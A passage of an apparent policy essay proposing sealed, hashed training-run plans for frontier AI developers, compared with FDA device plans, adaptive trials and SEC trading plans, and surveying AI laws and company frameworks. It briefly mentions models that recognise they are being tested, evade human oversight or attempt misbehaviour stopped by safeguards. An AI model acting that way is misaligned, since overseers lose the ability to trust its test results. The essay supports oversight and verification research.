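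The most useful limit lets an amendment add a safety test during the run but not remove one. If Alder decides that its hacking exercises are outdated, it can file better ones, and the tester runs both sets at every remaining checkpoint. If the scores conflict, Alder has to explain why, either in public or to the auditor. Running an extra test suite takes few resources, so the rule would burden Alder only if the old test was so faulty that it kept raising false alarms. In that case, Alder could ask the auditor for an exemption.

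### Medical devices, drug trials and share sales

Three US regulatory regimes outside AI have different rules for how someone can change a plan while holding information the public lacks.

The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI may want to retrain its software after the FDA has cleared the device, for example when hospitals buy a new type of scanner. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application, but a significant change outside it generally does, and so does a change to the plan itself.

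Suppose the plan lets a company retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners as often as it likes, provided that each new version still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of images. If a new version finds only 90%, the company records the failure and keeps the old one. This is very close to an if-then rule in a run plan. The main difference is that an FDA reviewer reads the company's plan first and can reject conditions that are too loose, whereas people outside Alder might not read a sealed plan until the run is over.

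Adaptive clinical trials are designed to change in response to their own results. Researchers might stop a trial early if a drug works very well, drop a dose that isn't helping, or enrol more patients. Under the FDA's 2019 guidance, researchers should plan these changes before the trial and control the risk of a false positive, which grows with each look at the data. If researchers test a useless drug five times as results come in, using the usual 5% standard each time, they will find a false effect about 14% of the time. A stricter standard of about 1.6% at each look brings the overall risk back to 5%. Alder could treat its five checkpoints the same way and require a lower score to stop early than to finish as planned.

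Under the guidance, an independent committee usually looks at the interim data and recommends whether to continue, while the company and the treating doctors stay blind. An outside tester who kept the scores sealed would do a similar job for Alder.

Planned rules don't always prevent disputes about results. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. That October, after analyzing more data, it announced that one of the trials had met its main goal. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, against the view of most of its outside advisers, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Biogen had followed a rule written in advance, but once it set aside the prediction of failure, experts could not agree on what the trials had shown.

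The third regime covers share sales, where the temptation looks most like a developer's. Company executives often know things that would move the share price, and US law forbids them to trade on it. Since 2000, Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has offered a defence to executives who adopt a written trading plan while they have no important inside information. Their shares can then be sold under the plan even if they have since learned some.

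Some executives appear to have abused Rule 10b5-1. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that sales under the rule's trading plans tended to come before bad company performance, and that executives tended to cancel their selling plans early when good news was on the way. Cancelling was easy because the law punishes trading on inside information, and an executive who cancels a sale hasn't traded. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, studied more than 20,000 plans. They flagged plans that began selling soon after adoption, covered only a single trade, or sold shares before the company's next earnings report, and found that sales under these plans tended to come before falls in the share price.

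These patterns don't prove that any one executive cheated, but a jury convicted one of insider trading in June 2024. Terren Peizer, who chaired the health company Ontrak, adopted two trading plans when he already had inside information that its largest customer might leave. He began selling on the next trading day after adopting each plan and avoided more than $12.5 million in losses. His was the first US criminal insider-trading case based entirely on trades made under such plans.

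In December 2022 the SEC tightened the rule. Directors and senior officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, and up to 120 days if the company hasn't yet reported its results for the quarter. They must certify that they have no important inside information. With narrow exceptions, only the company itself can use overlapping plans, or more than one single-trade plan in 12 months. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, so the waiting period starts again. Companies must also disclose each quarter when directors and officers adopt or end plans.

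| Regime | Change that needs no new filing | Larger change | Guard against informed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | Anything within the approved plan | New application to the FDA | A reviewer reads the plan first |
| Adaptive trials | Planned changes at planned looks | Dated protocol amendment | An independent committee holds the results |
| Share-trading plans | None to amount, price or timing | Counts as a new plan | Waiting period, one plan at a time |

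Several of the SEC's fixes would carry over to training runs. The limit on overlapping plans corresponds to the rule of one original plan per run, which stops Alder from filing eight plans and opening only one. Requiring disclosure of cancelled plans would also help, because Alder could otherwise abandon every run whose scores looked bad and report only the others. The register therefore needs an entry, with test results, for each run that ended early.

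The waiting period carries over less well. It works for shares because after 120 days the company has usually published the results that the executive knew about. But a model that is good at hacking after 8 × 10²⁵ operations will probably be at least as good after 16 × 10²⁵, so waiting between those two checkpoints wouldn't make Alder any less informed. Keeping the old test alongside the new one is a better safeguard because it works even when Alder knows exactly what the change will do.

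### Routine amendments, vague plans and urgent fixes

One objection is that developers will amend their plans so often that nobody reads the amendments. Drug trials give some support for this. Getz and colleagues at Tufts University reported in 2024 that 76% of trial protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in their earlier study. Amendments could be even more common in AI training, because changing a setting takes seconds. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a tool that lets people or AI agents adjust a run in progress. The paper defends this by pointing out that developers already intervene heavily by hand, and that the tool logs every intervention so that someone can replay it.

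Automatic logging suits small changes. Alder's 2,800 restarts could go into a log that software checks, as could any change within a declared range. Only changes outside the plan would need a written amendment, and only amendments to the tests, thresholds, checkpoint schedule or compute ceiling would need prompt attention from a person. The register could publish the number of changes of each kind. If Alder filed two amendments in one run and 40 in the next, people could ask why, even if they weren't allowed to read the amendments.

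If amendments are burdensome, developers also have a reason to write vague plans that never need amending. A plan that allows "adjustments to maintain stability" would cover everything Marin did, including the new architecture. The FDA can send such a plan back, but a register that holds only sealed hashes can't. One remedy is to write the ranges and if-then rules in a form that replay software can read, such as "clipping limit between 0.2 and 1.0" or a rule that specifies a loss value and a number of checks. If the software can't determine whether a change was allowed, the change needs an amendment. Alder would then have to file the same amendments with or without the vague clause.

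The software would not catch very wide ranges. The register could expose them, as it could generous compute ceilings, by showing how much of each range Alder used. But this check is weaker than a reviewer's refusal and takes several runs to work.

The most serious objection is that a rigid plan could delay an urgent safety fix. If Alder discovers that its model is attacking other computers, staff should be able to stop it without first drafting an amendment. US drug trial rules already let researchers change a trial at once to remove an apparent immediate danger to patients, as long as they notify the FDA and the ethics committee afterwards. Alder's plan could similarly allow it to pause the run, restrict access, tighten security or add tests immediately, and give it 24 hours to file the reason.

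Changes to the training need more care, even when the developer calls them safety fixes. The refusal training in Alder's first run took the hacking score below the threshold for tighter security, but it may have left the hacking skill in place for anyone who could get around the refusals. So when Alder uses the emergency rule to change how it trains, it should save a checkpoint just before the change, and the tester should run the full set of tests on that checkpoint and on later ones. The highest score should decide the level of security until Alder can show, by testing a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse, that the skill is gone.

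## Who holds the plans, and what present rules require

A sealed plan restrains Alder only if someone else can demand to read it and will notice if Alder never produces it. The public, a regulator or an auditor could do this, as could an escrow holder, a third party that keeps a document and releases it on agreed terms. No current law requires a developer to give any of them a run plan, but some rules already require documents that could include one.

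### Four possible holders

If Alder published its whole plan, anyone could compare it with the finished model, and nobody would have to open anything. Belfield adds that if people know when a powerful model is due, safety institutes can set aside staff to test it, and schools, police forces and job centres can prepare. But a public plan would also show competitors Alder's budget, data and likely release date, and might help thieves find the weights. Belfield notes that companies call their datasets commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness would expose copyrighted material and help people sue. Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting an original training recipe.

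If Alder publishes only a hash and a reveal date, anyone can see from the register that the date has passed, but nobody can make Alder reveal the plan.

A regulator can, and it can also compare companies' plans and see, for example, that one company has set a much more lenient hacking threshold than the rest. But an office that held every frontier developer's plans would attract spies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They suggest limiting it to the largest users of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The regulator could also hold only the hashes and read the plans on Alder's premises.

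In that case, only officials would notice an unopened plan, and they may be too few or too busy to act. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House adviser wrote that, as of mid-2026, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Anthropic's Mythos model raised security fears. If the register published a list of overdue plans, outsiders could press for action, as they can with Oxford's tracker for clinical trials.

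An auditor could read the plan on Alder's computers and take no copies, so fewer people would learn its contents. The auditor would also have access to the logs. But if Alder pays the auditor, it can end the contract, and a confidentiality agreement might stop the auditor from telling anyone that a plan stayed sealed. The rules should therefore require the auditor to tell the register whether Alder opened each filing, which the auditor can do without revealing the contents.

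Secrecy can also limit what an auditor sees. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them full access.

An escrow holder would release the plan on a fixed date, so Alder couldn't refuse or claim to have lost the salt. The holder has to check the deposit when it arrives, since Alder could otherwise hand over a blank file. It can do this without reading the plan if Alder encrypts the file first. Alder publishes a hash of the encrypted file and a hash of the key, a long random number. It gives the file to one institution and the key to another, so neither can read the plan alone. Each checks its part against the published hash. On the reveal date they decrypt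 the file, and if the result is gibberish, Alder has broken its commitment.

Developers could also put a deployed model in escrow. In one design, the developer includes a hash of each deployed model in the model's name, so customers can tell if it changes. The developer runs its published safety tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that signs a record of what ran there, and keeps complete transcripts. It then deposits the model, to be released from escrow under conditions set in advance, such as when publicly available models match or exceed it on every risk the company tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the deposited model gave particular answers.

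This design would establish which model the developer tested and what happened in the recorded tests. It wouldn't reveal rehearsals the developer ran elsewhere before choosing its prompts, so the developer would still need to file an evaluation plan in advance. The release condition suits weights, which could do harm if they were released early, but a plan should become public on a fixed calendar date.

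Two years might be long enough for most of Alder's recipe to lose its commercial value, but the model may have been in use for most of that time. Escrow therefore works mainly as a deterrent, and someone else has to read the plan earlier. An auditor could do so during the run. The public can see from the register how many plans Alder filed and which it has deposited, so a missing deposit would be visible within days.

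### Laws and codes

The main rules in force or due to take effect start from different events:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Earliest duty | What it fixes before a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission | Nothing about tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Write a safety framework | When tests fall due, across all models |
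| California's SB 53 | In full, developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework | Whatever the company puts in it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols | Whatever the company puts in them |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None that a court could enforce | No plan for each run |

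Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Alder plans to use 16 × 10²⁵, so it knows before training starts that it will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also expects developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run. But if Alder approved its budget on the day training began and then trained at a steady speed for 60 days, it could wait until day 14 to notify, after about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to include a checkpoint schedule or a list of tests.

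The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers tests. Signatories write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework lists the trigger points at which the company will run lighter tests during a model's life. A company can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, so they could amount to a checkpoint schedule.

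A company has up to four weeks after its notice to confirm its framework, though. In its first run under the Code, Alder could notify on day 14 and confirm its framework on day 42, when 70% of the training was done. For later runs, the framework would already exist, but Alder could still choose the prompts, tools and number of attempts for each test after the run had started.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, imposes some duties earlier. One of its risk tiers covers models that succeed half the time on hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must have strong protection against theft of the weights before it develops such a model. To comply, it must predict before training whether the model will reach the tier. If the developer filed that prediction, an auditor could later compare it with the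 test results.

California's SB 53 relies on companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Alder's framework promised a test each time the operation count doubled, skipping one would break state law, but SB 53 doesn't require that promise. Alder could also change its framework and wait up to 30 days, half the length of its run, to publish the new text and the reasons for the change. Its public report on the model isn't due until release.

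Under SB 53, a company may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes if it keeps the full text for five years. If the company also filed a salted hash of the full text on the day of publication, it could later prove that it hadn't changed the copy it kept.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 covers audits. Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises, but they can compare a run with a plan only if the company wrote the plan beforehand. None of these state laws creates a register of run plans.

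In practice, companies' legal documents focus on model release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers externally deployed models and some internal uses where there is a risk that a model gets round human oversight.

US federal rules once came closer to requiring advance notice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the government to collect information about planned as well as current training of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary testing programme. According to Hyperdimensional, the programme quickly became, in effect, a licence to release a model, and nobody knew what a company had to do to get one. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press described it as covering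 internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet these terms without writing down which tests will apply to a particular run.

### What companies have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Belfield quotes two that concern timing. In the first, the companies promised to assess the risks of their models across the AI lifecycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training". In the second, they promised to be open with the public about how they carry out their commitments, and to give home governments or other trusted bodies details too sensitive to publish. Each company decides what is appropriate, so one that shared nothing before a run could still claim to comply. But a company that keeps the first promise will have some kind of assessment before training starts, and it could file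 a hash of it the same day.

Early company frameworks came closer to a checkpoint schedule. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods, so a model trained with the same number of operations but twice as efficiently would need a new test. Before testing, OpenAI would train the model further to bring out dangerous skills. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months, between tests.

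If Alder tested its run at every twofold increase in compute, the tests would fall at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁵ operations. Testing at every fourfold increase would drop the ones at 2 and 8. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favors the shorter interval. It cites research in which one ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, and so between two of Anthropic's tests.

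These rules applied to every run and were public before each one began, so they worked partly as advance commitments. But each company calculated its own effective compute, and an optimistic or pessimistic estimate could change when a test took place. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 applies mainly to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports. Neither gives outsiders a list of the tests due at each point in a particular run.

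OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would require a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues. They don't require run-specific documents for other kinds of training.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes the approval process. After the training team writes the safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for weaknesses and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check it.

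The guidelines also call for some decisions that belong in an evaluation plan. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set thresholds that would block the run. Developers should also keep records of agents' actions in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation.

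A safety case of this kind is the closest thing to a run plan that a frontier developer has described. OpenAI could make it much more useful to outsiders by filing a salted hash of the safety case and the dissent report before training continues. The dissent report would be especially valuable after an accident, because it would show which dangers staff had pointed out beforehand.

The date of such a filing would also be useful. OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September 2026. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October after adding safeguards. On 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A dated hash would show whether it had finished a safety case by 1 October.

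In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full. He would add a rule that an attempt to misbehave counts as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. OpenAI would have to adopt this rule before the run, since it would otherwise decide what counts as an incident after seeing what its model had done.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among them mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could halt training as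 well as release. A law like this would be a good place to require run plans, because companies would already be filing a document before training. A risk assessment alone wouldn't be enough, since it can describe the expected dangers without stating which tests the company will run or how it will respond to the results.

### Secrecy

If Alder has to name a run when it files, competitors learn that a run is about to start, even if the filing is sealed. Belfield expects companies to worry that rivals will change their release plans in response. The register could publish new entries a few weeks late, as long as the receipt still goes out immediately and its date can be checked. Rivals would then learn of the run later, and the auditor would lose nothing.

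Belfield also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. A company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments and tell only its government which security level it has reached. He argues that companies avoid competition-law problems if they share sensitive information with the public or a government instead of privately with selected competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could hold the register's hashes without much risk, but it shouldn't hold the plans themselves, because its founders compete with one another.

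Companies sometimes disclose confidential information for the sake of safety. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI published internal figures on how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it. OpenAI also gave the range of scores in which it expects further major capabilities to appear. A run plan could contain that kind of prediction, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code.

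Better tools may eventually reduce the conflict between secrecy and checking. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a firm that makes hardware for this purpose, gives "Training is proceeding according to some agreed training code and data" as an example of a claim that outsiders could check without seeing the weights or data. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the checking methods and publishes the results, including failures. One rack holds far fewer chips than Alder's 100,000, so for several years companies will probably have to let some trusted person see the plan.

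### Cost and smaller developers

Belfield answers the cost objection by noting that companies already have most of the information. They know when and where they will train and how much computing they will use, and they should have predicted the model's abilities and planned its tests. Writing this down would cost little compared with a frontier run.

That is convincing for filing, but much less so for everything that follows. Auditors need staff, replay checks need chips and storage, and elicitation takes engineers weeks. Mowshowitz says that even companies with good intentions find close outside access expensive and annoying. Delays could be a greater burden still. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But those delays come from the safety work, and a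 company that does that work anyway only has to file to gain a way of proving it.

Small companies can't spread these costs over billions in revenue. The existing size thresholds protect most of them, but a rule that counts all the operations behind a model could catch a startup that adapts a large open model. The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act offer a workable solution, under which a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the duties would apply to a startup that used more than 10²⁵. This rule would miss a small amount of training aimed at a dangerous skill. But if the weights are public, anyone can do that training without registering it, so a duty on honest startups would add little protection.

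A company just below the frontier needs something short of a full plan. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that starts with cheap, preliminary tests. Such a company could file a single page naming those tests and a score above which it would stop and file a full plan. It would pay for expensive tests only if the results of the cheap ones justified them.

### Paperwork without penalties

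Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write rules for them that a company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy. OpenAI also has two documents. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law, and says its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to legal requirements.

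Alder could honestly have two documents, since a law may not cover everything a company does. But if it filed one plan with the regulator while its engineers worked from another, the hash would prove only that the filed plan existed. The law should therefore require Alder to file the document its engineers use, and an auditor should be able to ask them which one that is. Replay checks would probably expose a plan written only for the regulator.

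Mowshowitz also writes that if companies don't act in the spirit of the rules, the most anyone can do is notice. Advance commitments make noticing easier because a regulator can see that a test result is missing or a plan is unopened, but has to argue about whether a vague risk report is good enough. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as a sign of a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

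The penalty must still be large enough to matter. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 1% of a $100 million training budget. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. A regulator could also block a release until the company has opened every plan behind the model. Drug companies posted their results far more reliably when they needed the regulator's approval, and an AI company that has spent months training a model will want to sell it.

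Blocking a release has no effect on a model that Alder uses only inside the company, for example to write code or design the next model. In that case, the regulator may depend on staff to report a plan that nobody opened. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. A register would give a whistleblower something specific to report, such as the number of a filing that Alder's managers had told staff to ignore.
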